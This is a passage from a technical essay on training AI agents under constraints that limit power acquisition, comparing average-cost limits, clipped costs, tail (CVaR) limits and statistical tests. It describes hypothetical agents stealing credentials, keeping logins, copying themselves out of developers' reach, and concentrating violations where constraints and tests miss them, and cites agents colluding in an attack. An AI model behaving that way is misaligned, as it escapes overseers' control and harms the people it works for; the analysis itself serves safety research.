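When tasks differ, the agent concentrates its violations where power is most useful, which may well be in the tasks with the most valuable credentials within reach. Suppose 1% of tasks offer a gain of 10 for one unit of power, 5% offer a gain of 2, and the rest offer nothing. Under the same limit of 0.02, the best policy takes power in every task with a gain of 10, which uses half the allowance, and in one out of five tasks with a gain of 2. It randomizes only in the tasks with a gain of 2. This is consistent with a general result. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomize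 in more than K situations.

The KL penalty changes this only slightly. With the penalty, the best policy's odds of taking power are the reference policy's odds times $e^{(2-\lambda)/\beta}$. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy takes power in 1% of episodes, training without a limit multiplies the odds by about 485 million, and the agent takes power in practically every episode. Under the limit, λ needs to be about 1.93 instead of 2, and the agent again takes power in 2% of episodes.

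### Good behavior as credit

In this example an innocent episode has zero cost. The Safe RLHF cost model instead gives acceptable behavior a negative score, so good episodes can offset bad ones in the average. If safe episodes score −4 and bad ones +10, a share $p$ of bad episodes gives a mean of $-4 + 14p$. A limit of −3 then allows 7.1% bad episodes, and a limit of 0 allows 28.6%. The allowance grows as the good episodes improve, even though extra care in renaming files does not make up for stealing a credential. If training pushes the safe episodes down to −8, the limit of −3 allows 27.8% bad ones.

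In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" and show that it occurs in practice. They used a cost model released by Dai and colleagues to score answers from two models trained with Safe RLHF. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a mean cost of −6.92, far below the strictest limit in the original Safe RLHF runs, yet only 76.74% of its answers scored as safe. Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50, and 90.58% of its answers scored as safe. The researchers also started training from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied that constraint.

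The proposed remedy, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ before taking the mean. In the example with scores of −4 and +10, the mean becomes $10p$, so good episodes can no longer offset bad ones. RePO trains purely for helpfulness on answers that score as safe and applies the cost penalty only to the others. The penalty's weight can rise to a maximum during training but never falls. The share of safe answers rose to 91.46% for the Llama model and 96.08% for Alpaca-7B. These figures come from the kind of cost model used in training, so the separate GPT-4 evaluation is more convincing. GPT-4 judged 68.60% of the Llama model's answers safe with RePO and 45.91% with Safe RLHF. For Alpaca-7B, the figures were 72.03% and 51.16%.

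The clipping has to come before the averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also clips at zero, but only after averaging the cost and subtracting the limit. With scores of −4 and +10 and a limit of −3, its penalty would still be zero when 7.1% of episodes were bad. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* defends the average on the grounds that a limit on every sample would make training depend on the single worst response, which is brittle. That is a good argument against a literal limit on each response, but a weaker one against RePO's penalty, which still averages over a batch. For a power cost, I see no good reason to let safe episodes offset bad ones, so developers should probably clip each episode's score at zero.

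Even with low scores clipped, the cost model can understate how much worse the most extreme episodes are. If one agent keeps an administrator login and another copies itself to servers its developers cannot reach, nearly every annotator would say that the second took more power. A score gap of 5 already predicts 99.3% agreement, so training on comparisons does little to widen the gap to 1,000, even if the harm is a thousand times greater. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on squared scores to the cost model's loss. The penalty helps the model generalize but pulls extreme scores closer together.

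A score with a fixed maximum makes the problem worse. If every serious attempt to gain power has a cost of 10, the cost gives an agent that will make one anyway no reason to choose a smaller one. The same is true of the yes-or-no costs that Girgis and colleagues used for driving. A limit on the average would be much easier to defend if the cost grew in proportion to the damage, because an event a million times worse could then happen only a millionth as often.

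### Tasks that offer nothing to take

Most office tasks give an agent no opportunity to gain power. If only 5% of the training tasks do, a 2% limit on the average rate of taking power allows the agent to take it in 40% of those tasks. Engineers monitoring training would see the 2% average, but a customer whose task puts a spare administrator key within the agent's reach would face a 40% chance that the agent uses it.

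Negative scores make this dilution worse. Suppose again that safe episodes score −4, bad ones score +10 and the limit is −3. If 5% of tasks give the agent a chance to take power, it can do so every time and still have a mean cost of −3.3. The constraint holds, so λ falls, and training penalizes the behavior less and less.

Dai and colleagues included prompts unrelated to safety in their training data and adjusted the mix of prompts each round. This makes sense for a model that also has to be helpful, but it makes the average cost depend partly on the mix. Adding harmless prompts lowers the average without changing the model's answer to any prompt. The average rises when the agent moves to riskier work. If the agent takes power in 40% of openings and a company assigns it to server maintenance, where half the tasks have an opening, it will take power in 20% of its episodes, ten times the limit.

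Developers could instead average only over the episodes that offer an opening:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C_P \mid \text{the task offers an opening}\big] \le b$$

With $b = 0.02$ and a cost of 1 for each grab, the agent could take power in 2% of the episodes that offer an opening, and therefore in 0.1% of all episodes. Averaging over only these episodes is easy where the developers planted the spare credential themselves. It is harder with tasks from real companies, because somebody has to find the openings first. If the agent discovers one that nobody had found, the average leaves that episode out, so it would be sensible to keep an overall limit as well. The narrower average also uses less data, because only about 26 episodes in a batch of 512 would count.

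### What the average does guarantee

An average limit still gives some protection against rare, severe episodes if costs cannot be negative. Markov's inequality bounds the share of episodes with a cost of at least $c$:

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{c} \le \frac{b}{c}$$

Episodes that cost $c$ or more contribute at least $c$ times their share to the mean cost, so their share cannot exceed the mean divided by $c$. With a limit of 0.02 on the mean, at most 2% of episodes can cost 1 or more, at most 0.2% can cost 10 or more, and at most 0.002% can cost 1,000 or more. This holds for any distribution of nonnegative costs, however clever the agent is. The guarantee is much more useful if the scale gives catastrophic episodes very large costs.

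The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the agent in the two-choice example reaches it exactly. In a similar case from *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), a policy incurs no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of $L$ in the rest, so it satisfies the constraint whenever $0.05L$ is within the limit. If the limit is 1, the policy can incur a cost of 20 in one episode out of twenty.

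Markov's bound needs a lowest possible score. If no score can fall below $-m$, adding $m$ to every cost gives

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{b+m}{c+m}$$

With $m = 4$, $b = -3$ and $c = 10$, the bound is 1/14, the 7.1% from the earlier example. If scores have no floor, as in Safe RLHF, there is no bound, because low enough scores in other episodes can offset any share of bad episodes below 100%.

The inequality also assumes that the policy's true mean meets the limit, but developers only see estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies even its average constraint. Even at the bound of 0.002%, an agent that runs a million episodes could have 20 with a cost of 1,000 or more. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that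 the mean is only one statistic of the cost distribution and propose constraining the whole distribution instead.

### Rare cases in small batches

Suppose an agent takes power in 0.1% of episodes, at a cost of 1 each time. The chance that a batch of 512 episodes contains no power-taking is $0.999^{512}$, or about 60%. If the limit on average cost is 0.0005, the agent takes power twice as often as allowed, but after most batches the measured cost is zero and λ goes down. A batch with one power-taking episode has a mean cost of about 0.002, nearly four times the limit, and λ rises sharply. These errors largely cancel over many batches, and the moving average in Safe RLHF smooths them further, so λ should still drift upward.

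Rare episodes are a harder problem for the policy update, because PPO learns from the episodes it samples. If the agent doesn't take power in any episode in a batch, that batch contains no example of the behavior to discourage, however large λ is. If the agent takes power once in a million episodes, an example appears about once in 2,000 batches. Training may still reduce the behavior indirectly by discouraging milder versions of it, but the batches would give developers no direct evidence of this.

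Testing the finished model takes many episodes too. If the model took power in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, the chance of seeing $n$ clean episodes in a row would be $0.9999^n$. This drops to 5% at about 30,000 episodes, so developers need that many clean ones to say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If they find one case, they need about 47,000 episodes for the same conclusion. They cannot count episodes from training, because the policy changed after every batch. Thirty thousand long agent runs cost far more than thirty thousand chatbot answers, and someone has to check the transcripts. If only 5% of the test tasks offer an opening to take power, only 1,500 of the 30,000 runs test whether the agent would use one. Even if all 1,500 are clean, the agent could still take power in up to 0.2% of openings.

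Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial way around this. If episode $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a bad outcome, the chance of at least one in $n$ episodes is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If each of a million episodes has a one-in-a-million risk of a bad outcome, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each test prompt elicits the bad behavior, even if a single sample would probably look fine. They fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

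Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions in which a model could gain power, avoid going offline or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and forecast how many system prompts would make the model favor the bad option. The forecasts were off by a factor of about eleven on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method. That is impressive for behavior that had not appeared in the test set, but a forecast rate of 1 in 10,000 might still mean a true rate of 1 in 1,000. The method could warn developers of a problem, but it is too imprecise to certify that an agent stays within a tight limit. They also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does on open-ended tasks, and they did not test cases where real use differs from the test prompts.

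### When an average is enough

An argument for limiting the average is that most power acquisition will probably be small, frequent and easy to undo. For example, an agent fails to give up a login, leaves a scheduled job running, or asks for read access to more folders than it needs. An administrator can undo these in a few minutes. The total damage is roughly the number of cases times the harm from each, and the mean measures that.

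Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the general condition in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. An AI system may then behave badly for a while after its circumstances change, but developers collect the new data, retrain it, and lose little in the meantime. Christiano's formal target is that the total loss compared with an aligned model grows no faster than

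$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, and $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The loss per decision shrinks as $T$ grows, but the target is only useful if $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He can derive a bound like this for simple learning problems and argues more loosely that it should carry over to neural networks.

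A leftover login fits the low-stakes setting well. So might a slow accumulation of influence, which Christiano considers dangerous even when every step is small. If the cost model detects the steps, an average limit is a natural way to slow them. But he also says a low-stakes setting requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people. This assumption is awkward for a power constraint, because the worst actions the constraint should prevent are the ones that would violate the assumption.

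Defenders could respond by tightening the limit, which may reduce the reward very little. In the two-choice example, the mean reward falls by the multiplier times the reduction in the limit. Tightening the limit from 0.02 to 0.001 lowers the mean reward by 2 × 0.019, from 1.04 to 1.002.

| Limit on mean cost | Best mean reward | Episodes with power-taking, per million | Clean test episodes needed for 95% confidence |
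|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 20,000 | about 150 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0002 | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.00000002 | 0.01 | about 300 million |

I think this is the best part of the defenders' case. Where extra power is rarely useful, even less reward is at stake, so developers have little excuse for a generous limit. But a strict limit is hard to enforce. A single case in a batch of 512 puts the average cost about 20 times over a limit of 0.0001, and most batches contain no information about whether the agent stays within the limit. Also, if the cost model wrongly assigns a cost of 1 to 1% of ordinary episodes, the agent can only meet a limit below 0.01 by changing how it does ordinary work.

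Irreversible harm calls for the tightest limits. If one episode can do permanent damage, developers need to know the chance that this ever happens, which grows with use. An agent that takes power in 2% of episodes is more likely than not to have done so at least once after 35 episodes. Most of those cases would be minor, but suppose one in 10,000 is irreversible, for example because the agent puts a copy of itself beyond its developers' reach, where retraining the original model would not change it. Over a million episodes, the chance of at least one irreversible case is about 86%. If every case of power-taking were irreversible, keeping the chance below 1% over a million episodes would require a rate of about 1 in 100 million, as in the last row of the table.

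The mean also doesn't show whether bad episodes happen one at a time or all together. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each run one episode a day. If each copy independently takes power 2% of the time, about 20 do so on a typical day, and a day with 100 is practically impossible. If all the copies take power together on one day in fifty, the mean is still 2%. A security team can probably deal with 20 scattered cases, but 1,000 agents acting at once could combine the power each has gained. Copies of a model share weights, so an instruction or software fault that leads one to take power may affect them all.

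They can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated during a security evaluation and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The theory of optimal mixtures does not rule this out. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, the agent chooses a policy with a single random draw at the start and then follows it permanently. If a whole fleet shared that draw in the two-choice example, there would be a 2% chance that every copy took power in every episode, and the expected cost would still be exactly 0.02. Language models make new random choices as they write, so they are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but a shared trigger could have much the same effect.

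Correlation between episodes also weakens the tests. If developers collect 30,000 clean episodes in one afternoon, with the same software and similar instructions, they may have made only one observation of the conditions that matter. To learn more, they would have to vary the conditions and let copies of the model interact. They could also treat a joint run of many copies as one episode and score their combined gain in power, but a batch of 512 episodes would then require 512 joint runs.

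## The case for limiting the worst episodes

If a few episodes can cause most of the harm, developers can apply the limit to the worst episodes instead of the mean. One way to measure these is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. CVaR is familiar in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to choose investment portfolios with less risk of large losses.

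### Averaging over the worst share

Suppose 1% of an agent's episodes cost 100 each and the rest cost nothing. The mean cost is 1. A fifth of the worst 5% of episodes cost 100, so the mean cost of that group, its CVaR, is 20. Over the worst 1%, the CVaR is 100. An older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the cost that a chosen share of episodes does not exceed. For a 95% share, the VaR here is 0, and it would still be 0 if the costly episodes cost a million each.

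For a worst share τ, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C) = \min_{v}\Big\{v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-v,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The minimizing threshold $v$ is the VaR. In the example with τ = 0.05, $v = 0$ gives 1/0.05 = 20, while $v = 50$ gives 50 + 0.5/0.05 = 60. Simply averaging every cost above the 95th percentile would give 100, because only 1% of episodes lie above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the theory for distributions like this one, with probability concentrated at single values, which are common when people estimate risk from a finite sample.

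The formula fits into the Lagrangian with little change:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\Big(v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-v,\,0)\big] - b\Big)$$

With τ = 0.05, developers could set $v$ to the 95th percentile of $C$ in each batch, deduct $\lambda(C-v)/\tau$ from the reward of every episode with $C > v$, and raise λ whenever the estimated CVaR exceeded $b$. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) uses CVaR in a constrained objective for web agents. Its examples of failures include invalid form submissions and navigation errors that the agent can't undo. Earlier uses of CVaR were mostly in driving, robotics and finance.

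In the two-choice example, where taking power has a cost of 1 and all other episodes have a cost of 0, a limit of 0.02 on the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes lets the agent take power in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 2% under the same limit on the overall mean. An overall mean limit of 0.001 would have the same effect. CVaR, the mean cost of the worst fraction τ of episodes, equals the overall mean divided by τ whenever costly episodes are rarer than τ and the rest have zero cost. With a yes-or-no power cost, a tail limit on rare violations is therefore equivalent to a stricter limit on the average.

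Tail limits are useful when costs vary. Suppose an agent fails to give up a login in half its episodes, at a cost of 0.1, and steals a credential in one episode out of 10,000, at a cost of 100. The retained logins add 0.05 to the mean cost and the thefts add 0.01. Under a mean limit of 0.05, the agent can comply by retaining logins in 40% of episodes and stealing as often as before. The CVaR, or average cost, over the worst 0.1% of episodes would still be about 10, almost all of it from thefts. A CVaR limit of 1 would require the agent to cut thefts to about one in 110,000 episodes, but would let it keep retaining logins as often as before. Developers who care about both problems would need both limits.

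A tail limit also leaves much less room for good episodes to offset bad ones. In the earlier example with scores of −4 and +10, a limit of −3 on the mean allowed 7.1% bad episodes, while the same limit on the worst 5% allows 0.36%. The tail limit also ensures that no more than 5% of episodes score above −3 even if the scores have no floor, which Markov's inequality could not guarantee.

Peng and colleagues use a closely related clipped cost in RePO, with $v$ fixed at zero and τ at 1. Its threshold comes from annotators' idea of "unsafe" rather than from a percentile.

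### A test the model has to pass

Developers have only an estimate of whichever quantity they limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF, which may end without returning a model.

The researchers begin by setting some prompts aside. In one experiment they trained on 72,000 and kept 4,000 for a final test. They then train with a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but on a more pessimistic constraint:

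$$\bar{C} + K\,\hat{s} \le b, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's recent costs, $B$ is the batch size and $n$ is the number of reserved prompts. The values $t_B$ and $t_n$ come from Student's t-distribution and depend on $\delta$, the accepted probability of failure. With $\delta = 10\%$, $B = 128$ and $n = 4{,}000$, $K$ is about 0.5, so a policy whose costs have a standard deviation of 6 would have to keep its mean cost about 3 below the limit. The margin is there because training repeatedly checks the policy on the same data, which tends to make the policy look safer than it is.

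Next comes the test. The trained model answers the reserved prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the mean cost:

$$\bar{C} + t_n\,\frac{\hat{s}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers might go back to the model they started from. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of returning a model whose true mean exceeds the limit is at most δ.

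An option to return no model would be valuable for a power limit, because ordinary training always produces some model, and its developers will want to use it. But they could not simply retrain until a candidate passed. If ten bad candidates each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 65%. Each new attempt would therefore need fresh test prompts and a stricter δ.

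The researchers tested HC-RLHF on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A GPT-4-family judge compared the two methods on 100 unseen prompts, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 30%. The figures for harmlessness were 46% and 29%. The researchers also trained the Llama model with each method at five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each method had only one run per limit, so this result is suggestive at best. In 30 repeated trials with the smallest model and δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%.

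### The guarantee is still about a mean

HC-RLHF doesn't specifically limit the worst episodes, even though its training constraint includes a penalty on the standard deviation of costs. The penalty allows for sampling error. Its multiplier, $K$, shrinks as batches and test sets grow, so the penalty fades as the estimates improve. The standard deviation also rises when some answers are unusually safe.

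The agent that incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. With 4,000 test episodes, the t-test adds a margin of only about 0.2, so the agent would usually pass a limit of 1.5. That would be the correct result, since its mean cost is below 1.5.

Rarer events may not appear in the test at all. A thousand test episodes miss a 1-in-10,000 event 90% of the time, and 4,000 miss it 67% of the time. Suppose such an event costs 100,000 and everything else costs nothing. The true mean is then 10, but a test without the event measures a mean and a spread of zero. With 4,000 episodes, the model would pass a limit of 1 about two times in three, although δ is supposed to keep that chance at 10%. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, so this example doesn't contradict it. That approximation is reasonable for mild costs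 but poor for rare, enormous ones.

The researchers also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any costs within known bounds. If costs ranged from 0 to 100,000, that version would need about 11.5 billion test episodes to get its margin down to 1.

The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it applies to the cost model's estimates, even where they are wrong. The limit is hard to interpret because the researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

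### Comparing the whole range of costs

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose, replaces the mean with a comparison against the reference policy at every quantile of cost. If a policy's episodes are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the quantile $Q(q)$ is the cost at a fraction $q$ of the way up, so 10% of episodes have a cost above $Q(0.9)$. If none of the trained policy's quantiles is higher than the reference policy's, the trained policy exceeds any given cost threshold no more often than the reference policy does. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Applied to power, it would mean that training had not made acquisition above any given severity more common.

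The constraint used in training is looser. It adds up the improvements over the reference policy and requires the total to reach some value κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ average to 1 and set how much each level counts. Uniform weights treat all levels alike. CVaR weights are zero below $q = 0.9$ and 10 above it, so only the highest-cost tenth counts. Exponential weights rise smoothly, and with the researchers' settings the top level counts about 20 times as much as the bottom one. Since the constraint only compares scores, the zero point matters less than it does for HC-RLHF.

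The training algorithm samples two answers to each prompt, scores them, and pools the scores to estimate the quantiles. It then calculates how much a slight fall in each quantile would improve the constraint, smoothing the calculation so that it has a usable gradient. Each answer's total score is its reward plus λ times a credit. The credit is the sum of these improvements over all quantiles at or above the answer's cost, so lower-cost answers receive more credit. The algorithm then makes answers with high total scores more likely and adjusts λ.

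The credit depends on an answer's rank, not directly on the size of its cost. Suppose the policy has improved on the reference policy at every level and the weights are uniform. An answer at the 90th percentile then gets a credit of 0.1, one at the 99th gets 0.01, and the worst gets 0. The last two credits differ by 0.01 even if the worst answer's cost is a thousand times higher. An exact formula would divide by the density of answers around each quantile, so the size of the cost would affect the credit where high-cost answers are sparse. Chittepu and colleagues drop that division because they don't know the density. With CVaR weights, every answer below the 90th percentile gets a full credit of 1, so there is no pressure to lower the cost of an answer that is already low-cost.

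The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, with κ = 10, and compared it with Safe RLHF at a mean limit of −10. The two settings match because the reference policy's mean cost was close to zero. The researchers used the cost model to count how many answers to test prompts were safe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training.

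| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.55 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – |
| RAD, uniform weights | 0.92 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 0.88 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 0.97 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

With uniform weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from emphasizing high-cost answers rather than from comparing quantiles alone. The CVaR version had a lower weighted tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, as expected, since it stops rewarding improvements to low-cost answers. It was also less helpful. The exponential version matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness and looks like the better compromise.

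None of the differences on HarmBench is large, and each figure averages only three training runs. The CVaR version's lead there is smaller than the variation between runs. RAD also used a different optimizer from the Safe RLHF runs, a form of REINFORCE, which is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO and doesn't need the separate value network that those runs trained. A further difficulty for power is that "the tail" meant the worst tenth of answers, and an event that happens in one episode out of ten is not rare.

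### How the top 1% can escape

RAD's constraint adds up improvements over the reference policy and leaves out deterioration, because the maximum in its formula turns negative gaps into zero. Suppose training lowers costs by 10.2 at the bottom 99% of levels. With uniform weights, the total is 0.99 × 10.2, or about 10.1, which meets the bound of 10 no matter how much worse the policy is at the top 1%. If costs there rise by 2,000, the mean cost rises by 9.9 and the constraint still holds.

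Weighting the tail doesn't close this gap. With CVaR weights, lowering costs by 11.2 between the 90th and 99th percentiles is enough to reach 10, and the top 1% is again free to get worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove an identity that shows what is missing. Write $\rho_w$ for the weighted average of a policy's quantiles, which is the mean for uniform weights and the CVaR for CVaR weights. Then

$$\rho_w(\text{ref}) - \rho_w(\pi) = G - G'$$

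where $G$ is the total improvement in the constraint and $G'$ is the reverse gap, the total deterioration with the same weights. Requiring $G \ge \kappa$ therefore guarantees a reduction of κ only if $G'$ is zero. The researchers state this condition and expect $G'$ to approach zero as training converges.

That is plausible for harmful text, since 45% of the reference policy's answers were already unsafe and training mostly had to remove that behavior. But an agent might rarely take power at first, because it isn't capable enough or has never seen that it helps, and then learn new ways to do so from the reward. Its worst episodes would then become worse than anything the reference policy did. $G'$ measures this case, which the constraint omits.

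The constraint can also be impossible to meet when the starting model rarely takes power. If the reference policy takes power in 0.1% of episodes, at a cost of 100 each, and the other episodes cost nothing, a perfect policy can improve on it by only 0.1 with uniform weights, or by 1 with CVaR weights. If costs cannot be negative, no policy could meet a requirement of κ = 10, and λ would keep rising. For power, it would make more sense to limit $G'$ itself, which requires that training not make any part of the range much worse. Developers could also limit the CVaR directly, since any deterioration in the tail then counts in full.

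### Penalizing uncertainty and choosing a risk level

BCPPO, a method that Hou and colleagues tested on simulated robots, addresses rare events by estimating how uncertain its cost predictions are. It trains five networks to predict future cost, each on a different random selection of the data. If their predictions for an action differ, the cost side of the update penalizes that action more heavily. When the researchers removed part of the training data, the predictions differed more in the missing region, so these differences seem to mark situations that training has covered poorly.

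Hou and colleagues also examined the final policies from 175 runs with seven methods and found 18 that met the budget on average but exceeded it on CVaR. BCPPO itself isn't a tail limit, because λ multiplies the disagreement penalty along with the cost. Once the mean is comfortably within budget, λ can fall to zero, which removes the penalty. In one task λ was positive in just 0.1% of recorded updates. The CVaR figures are rough because each policy ran for only 20 test episodes, so its "worst 5%" was a single episode.

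A second line of work trains language models to improve their lowest-reward outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimizes for a fixed share of the worst outcomes. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let users change that share after training. They tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On a safety task with the smallest, a single adjustable model scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of answers, where higher is safer. A model trained separately for the worst 20% scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57.

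In the same experiment, training on the worst 10% also beat training on the worst 90% when the researchers measured the worst 80% of answers, by 9.14 to 8.74. On a task of writing positive film reviews, training on the worst 10% appeared to do worse, scoring 0.79 against 0.89, although the results varied a lot between runs.

These methods maximize a reward and set no limit on a separate cost, but their way of averaging would carry over well. They take the worst share of answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. When only 5% of tasks offered a chance to take power, the agent could take it in 40% of episodes on those tasks and still meet a limit of 0.02 on the overall mean. If developers computed the CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes for each task and limited the average of these values to 0.02, the agent could take power in only 4% of episodes on those tasks.

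Liu and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the risk level, and they warn that someone could use the setting to make a model less cautious. They suggest limiting it to a validated range and logging what users choose. For a power limit, there is little reason to let users or the agent change the setting.

### What a tail limit on power would need

The agent learns about a tail cost only from the worst episodes. In a batch of 512, the worst 5% is about 26 episodes and the worst 1% is about five. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) identifies this waste of data as a main obstacle to training with CVaR, along with "blindness to success", the failure to learn from episodes that went well. In a constrained version, the agent would still learn about reward from every episode, but it would not learn from the tail penalty how it kept costs down in its low-cost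 episodes.

The tail penalty can fail to provide any training signal. Suppose an agent takes administrator rights in 20% of episodes, at a cost of 1. Every episode in the worst 5% costs 1, so the threshold $v$ is also 1 and no episode exceeds it. The CVaR stays at 1 whether the agent takes the rights in 20% of episodes or in 6%, and raising λ doesn't change the policy because λ multiplies an excess of zero. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that blindness to success can trap training at a poor solution in a similar way. Developers could get around this problem by first limiting the mean cost, then focusing on a smaller share of the worst episodes as violations became rarer.

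That paper's other remedy is to sample risky conditions more often. In three test domains, the combined method learned faster and earned better returns than ordinary CVaR training, both on average and in the tail. For limiting power acquisition, risky conditions would be tasks with spare credentials, loose permissions or a deadline. If developers made such tasks 20 times as common in training as in real use, they would have to give each one a weight of 1/20 when estimating the CVaR for real use.

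Risky conditions for power acquisition are harder to find than those in a simulator, where the designers control all the dangers. Jones and colleagues discuss searching for prompts that produce a rare behavior, and point out that this may turn up cases so unlikely that no user would ever meet them, or miss real ones because the search covered the wrong prompts. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, which should at least resemble what the agent will face.

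Estimating the tail of the finished model also takes a lot of data. For costs between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound on how far a measured CVaR can fall below the true one. The bound depends on the number of episodes in the tail, which is τ times the total number of episodes. If the true CVaR over the worst 0.1% is 0.1, then with 30,000 episodes and 90% confidence the bound allows an error of about 0.33. This is larger than the CVaR itself, so the bound doesn't rule out a measurement of zero. With 3 million episodes, the allowed error falls to about 0.02.

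*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tracks an agent's safety state from step to step and constrains tail risk with one budget shared across the steps. Its risk measure gives more weight to high-risk outcomes. A shared budget suits limits on power acquisition in long tasks, since an agent may acquire a lot of access through requests that each look minor.

A tail limit also depends on a cost that separates bad episodes from much worse ones. Suppose the cost model scores a stolen administrator login at 10 and an escaped copy of the agent at 15. If the agent replaces three episodes of stolen logins with two escaped copies and one harmless episode, the tail's total cost stays at 30 and the CVaR doesn't change. Developers could assign costs by hand to grades of severity, such as 10 for the login and 10,000 for the copy. This corrects the trade-off but makes the CVaR estimate volatile. In a batch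 of 512 episodes with a limit on the worst 1%, one escaped copy raises the measured CVaR by nearly 2,000 and sharply increases λ.

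## The case for a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier

A moving multiplier drifts down over a run of batches within the cost limit and jumps after one that exceeds it, so some researchers prefer to fix the weight before training. The better fixed penalties apply only to the part of the cost above the limit. Safe RLHF's comparison with seven fixed weights seems to favor the moving multiplier, but it didn't test this kind of penalty because Dai and colleagues applied the weights to the whole cost.

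### Where the penalty applies

In the two-choice example, taking power raises the reward from 1 to 3 at a cost of 1, and the limit on mean cost is 0.02. If the agent takes power with probability $p$ and the whole cost is penalized with a fixed weight $w$, the mean penalized reward is $1 + (2-w)p$. The agent does best by always taking power if $w$ is below 2, and by never taking it if $w$ is above 2. At exactly 2, every $p$ is equally good, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose $p = 0.02$.

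Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example that doesn't involve probabilities. The task is to minimize cos $x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin $x$ within a limit. A weight below 1 on sin $x$ leads to $x = π/2$, which breaks the limit, while a weight above 1 leads to $x = 0$, where cos $x$ is largest. No weight picks out the right answer, which is in between.

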